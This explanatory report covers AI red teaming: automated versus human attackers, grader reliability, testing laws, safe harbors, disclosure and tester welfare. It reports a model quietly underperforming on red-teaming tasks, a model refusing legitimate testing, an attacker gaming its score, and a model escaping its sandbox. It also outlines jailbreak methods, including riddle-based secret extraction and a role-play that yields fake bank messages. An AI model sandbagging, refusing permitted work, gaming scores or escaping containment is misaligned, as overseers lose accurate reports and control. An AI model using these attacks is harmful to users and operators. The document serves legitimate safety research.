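The largest comparison of automated and manual work comes from Crucible, a website where Dreadnode sets puzzles such as getting a chatbot to reveal a secret. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 puzzles over 400 days. People who used automation on a puzzle eventually solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for people working by hand.

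Mulla and colleagues had to infer who was using automation. They treated more than 40 messages in a minute, or more than 1,000 in a session, as a sign of automation. They counted sessions of ten messages or fewer as manual, and used language models to help judge the unclear cases. These rules make automation look more successful, because someone who tries a puzzle three times and loses interest counts as a manual failure. People who write a script for a puzzle are probably also more skilled and determined than average. But people tended to automate the harder puzzles, which would hide some of automation's benefit.

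Mulla and colleagues examined roughly 6,600 pairings of a person with a puzzle, of which only 347 involved any automation. Purely automated efforts succeeded 76.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% for those that mixed automation with manual work. They still recommend a mixture, with people finding the promising idea and software trying its variations. Their figures don't support this advice, but it may still be good, since people might have switched methods only when they were stuck.

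Their examples are more convincing than the averages. One person got a secret in 12 messages by asking for a riddle with the secret as its answer, an approach that a script seems unlikely to produce. An automated session got a chatbot to reveal a hidden database table on its 614th attempt, after hundreds of small changes in wording that few people would have had the patience to try.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that people outperformed automated tools. They attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which were originally reported to keep attack success rates near zero. Attacks that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against Spotlighting, a defence that marks which text to trust, a fixed list of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search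 succeeded more than 95% of the time.

The search was a larger version of the loop in the refund example. One model wrote eight new attacks at a time, another scored them from 1 to 10, and the program kept a varied collection of the best. More than 500 people attacked some of the same defences for $20,000 in prizes. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the search succeeded 69% of the time and the people succeeded every time.

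The 100% is a collective result, so one success by any contestant counted. Most individual attempts failed. Against a defence called MELON, between 0% and 2.4% of submissions worked, depending on the model. A company that hires three testers shouldn't expect the results of 500. Crucible compared individuals with and without software, while Nasr and colleagues compared a crowd with one algorithm, so the two studies don't conflict.

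### Current models as attackers

Both studies used models that are now old. In July 2026, OpenAI described GPT-Red, a model it had trained to attack other models. OpenAI used GPT-Red to rerun a 2025 experiment in which people had looked for weaknesses in an earlier version of GPT-5. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, against 13% for the human red-teamers. GPT-Red also hijacked an agent that ran a vending machine, changing prices and cancelling orders.

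OpenAI was judging its own tool, and the comparison is fair only if the people had as much time and as many attempts as the tool. Still, a gap of 71 percentage points would be hard to explain by unequal conditions alone. OpenAI also has some evidence that the attacks were useful. One class that worked more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 works less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6.

Anthropic has reported a similar result. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (October 2026), an automated system beat the human results in all but one test and found weaknesses in safety classifiers within 48 hours. This is a second-hand account of a company's own test, so it adds only a little support to OpenAI's result.

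Buyers who don't have a laboratory's specially trained attacker may get much less consistent results. *DeepSeek vs OpenAI* (Blanco, 2026) describes a test in which Humanbound, a company that makes a red-teaming tool, had two models each attack the same customer-support bot in two runs of 97 conversations. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash obtained false refunds in 41 and 50 conversations, and OpenAI's gpt-6-luna in 7 and 10. A buyer who chose gpt-6-luna would have found less than a fifth as many failures in the same bot.

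Some models also refuse to attack. In Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, Dheekonda says that the model running his team's agent sometimes declined legitimate work because it classified the tester's goal as harmful, so his team used a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI as both attacker and grader. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI found in November 2026 that the model quietly underperformed on some red-teaming tasks. This is a good reason to check automated testers.

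The bank can run that check on the deliberately flawed chatbot it already built for hiring, which contains three known faults. The engineer can point the tool at it before every major test. If the tool misses the open balance lookup there, finding no faults in the real chatbot is weak evidence that it is secure.

### What people still find

The best recent evidence comes from ordinary penetration testing. *Beyond Automation* (2026) compares 40 participants in 20 matched pairs, where only one member of each pair could use a language model. In 18 pairs, the person with the model had both a higher score and more findings. Participants with a model averaged 9.4 findings of high or critical severity, compared with 4.1 for those without.

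The two groups made 120 distinct findings. Both groups made 46 of them, 58 came only from the group with models, and 16 came only from the group without. Of those 16, ten were high severity and one was critical. Some of this difference is probably chance, because any two groups of 20 testers would each find things the other missed. The result is still a reason not to give every tester the same tool and instructions.

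*The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, August 2026) reported a similar pattern in Hack The Box's contests. Teams with AI help were faster, but the top human team solved more challenges. The targets weren't AI systems, and Hack The Box sells training to human hackers.

People have a clearer advantage when nobody has defined the fault yet. An automated tool can find only faults that its grader recognises. A grader that checks for banned words would have passed every recording in which GPT-4o imitated its user's voice. It would also pass a chatbot that gives correct debt advice in a tone that would upset a frightened customer. Once a person has described such a fault, software can test for it thousands of times.

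### The cost of checking the grader

Suppose the bank's tool makes 10,000 attempts, of which 1% really succeed. With the same error rates as before (90% of violations caught, 2% of harmless answers wrongly flagged), the grader flags 288 answers, including 90 real violations, and misses the other ten violations. The table shows how long people would take to read the answers at three minutes each, assuming they make no mistakes.

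| What people read | Answers | Hours | Real violations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10,000 | 500 | 100 |
| Everything the grader flagged | 288 | 14.4 | 90 |
| Only what a second, similar grader also flagged | 85 | About 4 | 81 |

The grader cuts the reading time from about three months to two days. At $100 an hour, the review costs $1,440 instead of $50,000. A second grader saves another ten hours but misses nine more real violations. The figures in that row are based on the assumption that the two graders make independent mistakes. Two language models may well misread the same answers, and the second would then remove fewer false alarms.

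Reading a random sample of the unflagged answers won't recover the ten missed violations. If the bank spent 15 hours reading 300 of them, it would have about a 73% chance of finding none. Such a sample can help detect a terrible grader. If the grader caught only 6% of violations, 300 unflagged answers would have about a 94% chance of containing at least one. To measure a good grader, the bank should give it 100 known violations and count how many it catches.

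*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) reports recall as low as 6% among graders tested on 596 answers that people had already labelled. Three general-purpose language models caught between 6% and 65% of the successful jailbreaks, while a classifier trained for the job caught 97.4% but also flagged many harmless answers. In a set of answers containing 100 real violations, the worst model would report about seven violations and the classifier about 117.

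Other checks found smaller errors, but mostly in the same direction. The grader behind the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) missed 23.6% of true jailbreaks in a sample of 600, including 33% of those in biology. It wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of harmless answers in every field except chemistry, where the rate was 7.6%. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a grader caught 69% of the violations that a human annotator found in 618 mostly difficult answers. So published success rates may be too low as often as they are too high.

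The human labels aren't perfect either. Red-teamers without specialist knowledge of the subjects labelled the answers for *AI Security Leaderboard*, and someone who isn't a chemist can't easily tell whether dangerous chemistry instructions would work. The bank has the same problem with mortgage advice, so compliance staff should label those answers.

An automated attacker makes grading harder because it is rewarded for a high score and may get one without a real success. Nasr and colleagues saw an attacker learn to repeat a phrase many times so that the target would echo it. This raised the score but gave no evidence about the defence. They checked all their successful attacks by hand.

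An ordinary program is the best grader whenever a failure involves an action. In the indirect prompt injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, code checked whether the agent had made the harmful tool call, and a language model then judged whether the final answer hid this from the user. For the bank, a program can check whether the coding agent opened a password file, so the language model only has to judge vaguer things, such as whether the chatbot made a promise.

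*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares grading methods using the same underlying language model, because a change of model can change the grades. For the same reason, the bank should retest its grader after each update. Otherwise, a change in the grader could look like a sudden improvement in the chatbot.

Even correct grades can produce a misleading summary. Dheekonda and colleagues report a success rate of about 85% against Meta's Llama Scout. But their results list 401 full jailbreaks, 20 partial ones and 253 refusals out of 674 attacks, which would make the rate 62% even counting the partial jailbreaks. The 85% matches the 573 "findings" divided by the 674 attacks, so it seems to include 152 attacks that the same results class as refusals. A manager who saw only the dashboard would have no reason to suspect this.

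A large number of findings can also be one attack repeated many times. The bank's 90 violations, for example, might come from only five faults. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training agents on more prompt injection attacks left them easier to hijack.

### How the job changes

The case study by Dheekonda and colleagues took about three hours and covered 68 harmful goals. The tester wrote no code, but described the objectives in ordinary language and reviewed the results. Dheekonda and colleagues say that such work used to take weeks, but they didn't time anyone doing it the old way or compare their agent's choices with an expert's. Llama Scout was also a fairly easy target by 2026. Still, it is plausible that an agent could pick and run the attacks while a person decides what to test and which risks are acceptable, as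 they describe.

The tester first designs scenarios. "Try to get a false refund" is too vague for software, so the tester has to specify who the customer is, what the account contains, what the chatbot is allowed to offer and what counts as a promise. A good set of scenarios also includes customers who deserve a refund. An attacking agent with a command line also needs limits, such as harmless test files, so that it can prove access without deleting anything.

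The next task, checking the grader, calls for the habits of someone trained in machine learning. The tester labels a set of answers by hand, measures the grader's errors on each kind of fault, and repeats this when the model or the rules change. Dreadnode's software lets a reviewer overrule a grade and then recalculates the totals. This is useful, but it corrects grades only for answers someone has read.

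Judging severity is harder to automate. A grader can detect that the chatbot revealed a balance, but it may have no information that the account holder is hiding from a violent former partner. People also have to decide whether strange behaviour that breaks no rule is a new harm, and persuade a developer or executive to act on it.

The bank's outside experts had ten days for exploration in their 25-day test. With a good tool, they might spend four of those days on scenarios, one on running them, two on checking the results and three on trying their own ideas by hand. This split is only a starting point, but the manual work is the easiest part to cut and the most likely to reveal something nobody planned for.

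### Whether employers will need fewer people

The case for a shrinking workforce is much stronger than it was a year ago. OpenAI and Anthropic both report automated attackers that outperform human ones, and software can repeat an attack overnight for little money. Target models are also improving. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) worried that ordinary prompt-writing might stop working once targets became more capable than their attackers, so they evaluated more than 600 pairings of attacking and target models in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. The same concern applies to human attackers.

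The laboratories' spending suggests otherwise. Anthropic helped fund Gray Swan's largest human contest in the same month as the report of its automated success. OpenAI raised its bounties and brought in outside attackers in November, four months after it described GPT-Red. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* covers both Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, and the company's human contests. Companies that had stopped learning from people would have little reason to keep paying them, although contests also bring publicity and training examples.

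Buyers of ordinary security testing seem to have become more cautious about automation too. *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a survey by Cobalt in which the share of organisations relying solely on AI automation fell by 20 percentage points. Cobalt sells security testing, so it benefits if customers distrust a fully automated alternative.

None of this measures the effect on jobs. Postings for penetration testers fell sharply between the second and third quarters of 2026, but employers don't say whether software was the reason. The work most exposed to automation is probably writing many versions of a known attack, which some of the lowest-paid contracts ask for. People who build automated attackers are in a better position. OpenAI, for example, advertises up to $445,000 for a researcher to build them.

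If tools take over the simple prompts, beginners will lose some of the practice that used to teach them what a real failure looks like. An employer can replace part of that practice by having a junior tester and an experienced one grade the 288 flagged answers separately and then compare their grades. This takes about 14 more hours, and the disagreements show where the grader's instructions are unclear.

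## Legal duties, legal protection and disclosure

Some laws now require a small number of very large AI developers to test their models. Other laws can get outsiders into legal trouble if they do the same kind of testing without the model owner's permission.

### Which laws require testing

This was the position in December 2026:

| Rule | Who it covers | What it requires | Does it call for red teaming? |
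|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Documented adversarial testing | Yes, mostly under the name "adversarial testing" |
| EU code of practice | Developers that sign it | Up-to-date evaluations, usually with outside evaluators too | By name, as one example of a method |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | A published framework and summaries of risk assessments | Makes it likely |
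| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Much the same as California | Makes it likely |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers | Much the same, plus a yearly independent audit | Makes it likely, and auditors check any promise to do it |

None of these duties falls on the bank, which doesn't train models, although its financial regulator may want security tests for other reasons.

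The AI Act imposes the most direct duty. *Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". The Act presumes that a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 doesn't mention red teaming, but an annex on documentation gives it as an example of adversarial testing. According to the European Commission's *Recital 114*, an explanatory passage of the Act, the testing can be internal or independent, "as appropriate".

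The code of practice is much more specific. CSET (2025) called its safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models. The code is voluntary, but the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says that developers can use it to show they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta isn't listed as a signatory, so it has to show compliance in some other way.

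The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) tells signatories to check whether their safeguards withstand jailbreaking, which is hard to do without a red team. It suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Evaluators might qualify through a doctorate, equivalent engineering experience or three years' work in a relevant field, so they don't necessarily need a degree.

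Signatories must also bring in independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions. A developer can go without them if the new model is as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. An independent evaluator has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. A testing firm that earns most of its income from one laboratory probably wouldn't qualify as independent of that laboratory, but it is unclear from the definition whether an ordinary fee counts as dependence.

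The Act has a gap for models that are never released. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* reproduces a clause that excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Under Recital 114, however, developers should evaluate a model before they first sell it. The two passages are consistent if a developer must be able to show that it tested any model it sells, while the duty may not cover models it never releases. That would be a serious omission, because OpenAI's unreleased model escaped its sandbox during development.

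The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### What the American states ask for

California's law is mainly about disclosure. *California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced by AGORA, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. Catastrophic risk means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The framework has to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess that risk, and the report for each new model has to state how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer could apparently comply by reporting that no outside evaluators were involved, but a developer that promises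 red teaming in its framework and then skips it breaks the law.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) similarly describes New York's amended law as one under which developers assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) notes that advocates had pushed for independent audits in both states, but both dropped the requirement from their final laws.

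Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it.

The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law's framework requirements, not whether the model is safe, and might never send the model a prompt. If the company promises in its framework that outside testers will attack the model for 20 days before each release, the auditor can check that they did. A promise of "appropriate testing" leaves little to check, which gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to keep the wording vague.

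### What an outside tester risks

Staff and contractors normally have written permission to attack a system, but outsiders often don't. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes the American laws that a company could use against these outsiders.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. How it applies to jailbreaks is unsettled. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in 2021, ruling that people don't exceed their access merely by misusing information they are entitled to reach. Someone who gets a chatbot to write an offensive poem therefore seems fairly safe, but a tester who gets an agent to open another customer's files is at much greater legal risk, because the tester was not entitled to open them.

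Testers can also face criminal penalties. Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to charge people for good-faith security research. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026), HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, says that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The policy refers to security flaws, so a tester looking for racist answers can't rely on it as confidently as one looking for leaked passwords. It also doesn't stop a company from suing. Some outputs, such as certain sexual images, are illegal to produce whatever the tester's motive.

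Copyright law is another concern. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans bypassing technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Researchers asked for an exemption to study bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. In October 2024 the Copyright Office recommended against it, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, agreed. The office took the researchers' concerns seriously but thought their difficulties came mostly from companies' terms and account bans, which an exemption wouldn't remove.

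That reasoning suggests that section 1201 isn't the main obstacle, but it isn't a ruling that jailbreaks are lawful. An existing exemption for good-faith security research doesn't clearly cover research on bias, and it requires the owner's authorisation when the program runs on somebody else's computer. The government reconsiders exemptions every three years, and the next decision is due in October 2027.

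In practice, testers are more likely to have an account suspended than to lose a lawsuit. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was showing that its image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures, and the artist soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions. In its terms at the time, Midjourney warned users that if they infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

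The paper draws this evidence largely from the experiences of its authors and their colleagues, and acknowledges that the evidence leaves out anyone the risk deterred entirely. Its examples of legal action against researchers come from conventional security and social media. In the nearest AI case, OpenAI alleged, while defending itself against *The New York Times*, that the newspaper's research into its model was hacking. Still, a ban can be a heavy penalty for someone whose other work depends on the same account.

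### The safe harbor proposals

Longpre and colleagues want AI developers to make a legal promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's disclosure rules, and a technical promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts, or at least to give them a fair appeal. Both promises would cover research into any model behaviour the company's rules forbid, including hate speech and misinformation, whereas most existing promises covered only conventional security faults. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) makes the same case to American policymakers, pointing out that Congress encourages companies to protect security research but not AI safety research.

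Longpre and colleagues say legal protection would depend on what people did, judged afterwards, so criminals could not get it just by claiming to be researchers. Someone who sold a jailbreak or used it for fraud would have broken the rules and could still be sued.

This works well for lawsuits but less well for account suspensions. A company that sees a user asking for nerve agent recipes has to decide immediately whether to cut them off, and learning a month later that the user wasn't a researcher would be too late. The paper's other suggestion, which handles this better, is for universities or non-profits to approve researchers beforehand, give them traceable access, and answer for any misuse. However, Longpre and colleagues admit that a company might accept only a few friendly institutions.

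They also object to companies deciding on their own whether a researcher acted in good faith. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over that question. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a standard policy for conventional security research, instead settles disagreements by common practice in the field. It advises researchers to ask before doing anything borderline, and it excludes extortion outright.

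### What companies have adopted

OpenAI extended its safe harbor to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the 2024 proposal, though Longpre and colleagues thought the safe harbor's scope remained unclear. IBM's policy (2025) defines good-faith research as looking for a "security flaw or vulnerability", so it does not protect people who test for biased answers.

HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbor for AI research in January. Companies that adopt it treat good-faith testing as authorised, refrain from legal action, waive some of their terms of service and support researchers if a third party sues them. HackerOne runs bug bounties for its customers, so it gains if more people feel safe taking part. Its announcement didn't name any company that had adopted the policy.

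The promise covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If the bank adopted it, a researcher could attack the balance lookup without fear of action by the bank, but the company that supplies the model could still close the researcher's account or object to the jailbreak. The bank should get its supplier's agreement before inviting anyone to test.

The EU code comes closest to what Longpre and colleagues wanted. Signatories promise not to take "legal or technical retaliation" against independent evaluators who test models already on the market, which rules out account bans as well as lawsuits. They must also give enough evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse private data, endanger the public or use their findings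 to make threats.

But the developer selects these evaluators, using criteria it publishes. Someone who finds a jailbreak without having applied can't count on the same protection.

### How disclosure differs from ordinary software

In conventional security, a researcher who finds a fault usually reports it privately to the software's maker and waits, often for 90 days, before publishing. This gives the maker time to write a patch and a reason to do it quickly. Longpre and colleagues propose the same arrangement for AI. Under the EU code, developers can't delay an evaluator's publication by more than 30 business days (about six weeks) unless an exceptional reason, such as a materially higher risk, justifies a longer wait.

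Anthropic's policy, as CyberScoop describes it, supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to coordinate the timing. But Longpre and colleagues found that researchers disagreed widely about whether to warn a company before publishing and whether to release the prompts that worked.

The software model fits AI quite well when the fault is in the software. Once a developer has closed the bank's open balance lookup, for example, the researcher can publish the details without endangering anyone. The software model fits jailbreaks much less well because they seldom have a complete fix. At the end of the 90 days, the company might say the fault is fixed and the researcher might disagree. They should agree at the start on a test for whether it is fixed, such as a jailbreak success rate below 2% on new wordings.

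One successful attack is usually enough to demonstrate an ordinary software fault, and Anthropic's policy reflects this by asking researchers to do only what is "minimally required" to show that a vulnerability exists. But a jailbreak report is far more useful with a success rate. Measuring one takes dozens of attempts, each of which may produce more forbidden material. Researchers can reduce this conflict by choosing a mild example. If a jailbreak makes a model ignore all its rules, a researcher can demonstrate it about as well by requesting an insulting limerick as by requesting a poison, and can ask permission before going further.

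AI does have one advantage in that a company hosting its own model can change it for every user at once, whereas millions of people may ignore a software update. Open-weight models lack this advantage because nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

Most reports should go to the company that can fix the problem, which may be the maker of the product rather than of the model. The regulator is seldom the right place to start. California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services, but an ordinary jailbreak doesn't qualify, because these incidents involve deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes such harm more likely.

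When publishing, a researcher should normally describe the weakness, the versions tested, the success rate and the company's response. The researcher can share prompts that still work, and any dangerous text the model produced, only with the developer and trusted researchers who want to check the result. Withholding this material makes the finding harder for everyone else to verify, so it is justified for instructions on making a weapon but not for output that is merely rude.

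### One jailbreak that works on three models

Suppose an independent researcher discovers that a long role-play about staff training gets a chatbot to write convincing fake bank messages. The chatbot belongs to an imaginary company called Ash, which has a safe harbor for AI research. She suspects the trick also works on models from two competitors, Birch and Cedar. Birch's safe harbor covers only security faults, and Cedar has none.

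She has permission to test at Ash, so she runs the role-play there 50 times with an invented bank and gets 34 fake messages. Ash's promise doesn't protect her at Birch or Cedar, where even one attempt may break the terms of service. If she needs those accounts for her living, she should not test their models, and should just warn both companies that they may be affected. She accepts the risk but limits it by making only five attempts on each model. Three work at Birch and one at Cedar.

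She then reports to all three companies on the same day. Each report includes the prompt, the model version, the numbers of attempts and successes, and an explanation of who could misuse the fault and how. She tells each company that two others have received a similar report, and proposes publishing in 90 days. If she told only Ash, its engineers might discuss the fix publicly while the other two models were still exposed. She also reads the rules of any bounty before accepting money, because they may restrict what she can publish.

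The software industry has dealt with shared flaws before. The researchers who found Spectre told the main chip makers in 2017, and the companies worked on defences for about half a year before the flaw became public. A neutral coordinator can help when there are many companies or one doesn't answer. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has long done this for software, and in April 2025 it published a notice about two jailbreaks that worked on chatbots from several developers. The researcher might want its help in any case, because a jailbreak that works on three models may well work on others she hasn't tried.

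Ash changes its model after three weeks and invites her to test it again. None of 50 new attempts works, so the success rate is probably below 6%, down from 68%. Birch asks for six months. Cedar doesn't reply. Her next five attempts on Cedar's model all fail, but that is poor evidence of a repair because only one of her first five worked.

If she publishes the prompt as soon as Ash has fixed its model, criminals can use it to attack the other two companies' models. But if she waits until all three companies are ready, the slowest can delay publication indefinitely. She therefore extends the 90-day deadline only if Birch explains what it still has to do and commits to a new date. Otherwise, she publishes on day 90 without the prompt, saying which companies responded and which fault remains open. Users of Birch's model then know to be careful, and reporters can ask Birch why it needed six months.

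### If one company offers a contract

Suppose that on day 20, Birch offers the researcher $5,000 to help with the repair and sends her a nondisclosure agreement covering "all information relating to vulnerabilities in Birch's models". If she signs it as written, she may lose the right to publish a fault she found before she worked for Birch. The same prompt works on all three companies' models, so discussing it with Ash and Cedar might also breach the agreement.

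She should ask Birch to exclude from the agreement anything she knew before signing, and to let her notify other affected developers and talk to the authorities. The agreement should also say when she may publish. Birch can reasonably ask her to protect its source code and its customers' data indefinitely, but it is much harder to justify keeping the fault's existence secret for that long. If Birch refuses these changes, she can turn down the $5,000 and keep to her original timetable.

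Her position would be worse if she had found the jailbreak while under an agreement, for instance in a private arena where vetted testers attack unreleased models. She would then need the client's written permission before telling anyone else. If the client refused, she could ask it to warn the other companies, directly or through an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum. Repeating the attack from her own account wouldn't free her from the agreement.

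State law helps some employees in this position. According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), California bars frontier developers from using contracts that stop certain staff from reporting a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, to the authorities or to managers who can investigate. Illinois has a similar rule for employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Neither rule gives employees a general right to tell the public, and they may not cover freelancers. Fake bank messages wouldn't be serious enough for either rule to apply.

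Outsiders have less reason to trust a tester's approval when the tester is bound to secrecy. Gillespie and colleagues warn that people who red-team for their own employer may be unable to raise concerns publicly without breaching an agreement. Outside testers can be in the same position. Under the EU code, evaluators can be required to keep commercial secrets, but their contracts should protect their freedom to reach their own conclusions. A buyer who wants to advertise an independent test should therefore let the testers publish their conclusions, including unfavorable ones, after a fixed delay.

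## Protecting the people who do the testing

Secrecy agreements can also stop testers from talking about how the work affects them. To find out whether a chatbot will help a stalker, someone has to write as a stalker would, read the answer and keep improving the request until it works. Testers can spend hours on violent, sexual or hateful material this way. A *WIRED* investigation found that hundreds of contractors on a Meta project had posed as teenagers to see how chatbots handled suicide, drugs and sex (described in Constantin, 2026, *Meta posed as teens to test rival AI chatbots*). There is fairly good evidence that such sessions upset people, but much less on how often they cause lasting harm.

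### How it differs from content moderation

Content moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules. Red teamers see much of the same material, including hate speech and child abuse, and some people do both jobs. But red teamers get a model to produce the material, whereas moderators review what strangers have made. Gillespie and colleagues describe testers who play a harasser or trafficker, plan how that person would get past the safeguards, and then judge the result. Testers are more successful when the output is worse, and Gillespie and colleagues think this work can lead to moral injury, which is distress at having acted against one's own moral code.

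Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, call red teamers' work "interactional labor" and argue that taking part in a harmful exchange can do harm that watching one doesn't. They cite research on American veterans in which those who had killed had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), even after accounting for how much violence they had seen. The comparison is weak because red teamers don't hurt anyone.

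Their other comparison, a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, is closer to red-teaming. Participants gave electric shocks to a character they knew wasn't real, and still showed physical signs of stress, though weaker ones when the character communicated only by text. Pretending to be cruel to a machine is therefore plausibly stressful, but stress during an experiment is very different from PTSD.

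### What researchers have measured in red teamers

Much of the writing on this subject contains no measurements. Gillespie and colleagues, drawing on their earlier research, ask in an essay who decides which harms to test for, who does the work and how it harms them. They worry that AI companies will repeat the early history of social media, when platforms relied on employees' gut feelings about harm and neglected moderators. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*, by Zhang and colleagues, is a proposal for a one-day workshop in 2024 for 20 to 30 academics and practitioners. Zhang and colleagues ask how organisations could protect testers but report no results. In a position paper, Pendse and colleagues borrow remedies from actors, therapists, war photographers and moderators.

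These papers aren't independent. Jina Suh of Microsoft Research co-wrote all three, and also *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024), the study that Gillespie's and Pendse's papers mainly rely on for evidence about red teamers. *AURA* surveyed 67 content workers and interviewed 22 between June and August 2023. Only nine survey respondents did any red teaming, and five of those also labelled data or moderated content. Seven interviewees did red teaming.

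In the interviews, one tester described having to read white supremacist blogs, learn how people talked there and bring the language back to the team. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the better people were at red teaming, the worse they could feel about themselves. But the survey results were milder. Average sleep quality was between "fair" and "good", and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare.

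Pendse and colleagues nevertheless cite this study, along with press accounts, as showing that red teamers "are currently experiencing traumatic distress". Some surely are, but a survey of nine people can't show how many. Zhang and colleagues later showed their list of problems to 14 content workers in workshops, and moral injury was among the three problems the workers agreed with least. Only one of the 14 described themselves as an AI tester, so this is weak evidence against moral injury in red teamers.

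The best measurements of how red-teaming affects testers come from *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026). Kim, Lim and colleagues recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, a group that many Koreans look down on. Each participant spent up to 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot to produce prejudiced statements about people like them, and filled in psychological questionnaires before and after.

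Participants' distress and negative feelings rose sharply (Cohen's *d* was about 1 for both, and 0.8 is conventionally large). Their view of their group's standing fell, but their personal self-esteem didn't change significantly. Five of the 20 had reactions that worried the researchers, including a pounding heart, shame, and accepting the insults instead of contesting them.

Participants could be hurt whether or not they got the model to produce something harmful. One who got nothing harmful felt ashamed of having repeatedly tried to make the model call him inferior. Others felt both hurt and proud, and 14 of the 20 thought the session was too short.

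Kim and colleagues didn't follow up with participants, so nobody knows how long the distress lasted. They also had no control group, so nobody knows whether insults about another group would have been as upsetting. Their recruitment could have skewed the results in either direction, because they looked for people whom this stereotype had already hurt but excluded seven applicants with signs of trauma. The participants also weren't professionals, who might get used to the work or might be affected more over time.

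Not every group of testers has reacted badly. According to Pendse and colleagues, Anthropic measured the well-being of its early crowdworkers and found that they felt positive about their tasks, though the company was studying its own project.

The evidence of lasting harm comes mostly from content moderators. Pendse and colleagues cite studies reporting insomnia, depression and intrusive thoughts in moderators, and a survey of 188 moderators in which those who saw distressing content more often were more distressed. Moderators also tend to spend more time on such content than red teamers do. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, 61% of all respondents handled content for 30 to 40 hours a week, while the median for red teamers was 15 hours. Moderators' rates of illness therefore can't be applied directly to red teamers, although a full-time tester may face similar risks.

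### Protective measures, in order of use

The first protection is the right to decline a topic, and it depends on an honest job description. One content worker told Zhang and colleagues that the current job advert for the worker's team was "absurdly vague" about the work and its impact. Kim and colleagues let participants stop at any time with full pay, and one ended the task ten minutes early. The researchers also screened applicants with a trauma questionnaire. Employers should take legal advice before doing the same, because discrimination law in many countries restricts questions about applicants' mental health.

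The right to decline seems basic enough to offer without waiting for a trial to show that it helps, but it is hard to use. Gillespie and colleagues point out that employees may not be in a position to refuse. Refusals can also push the work onto someone else. In the Chinese interviews by Ren and colleagues, the engineer at an online retailer said that men who disliked reviewing AI-generated pornography moved to other work or left. Managers gradually gave the job to women, whom they thought less likely to quit. Managers who let people decline should therefore track who gets the unwanted topics.

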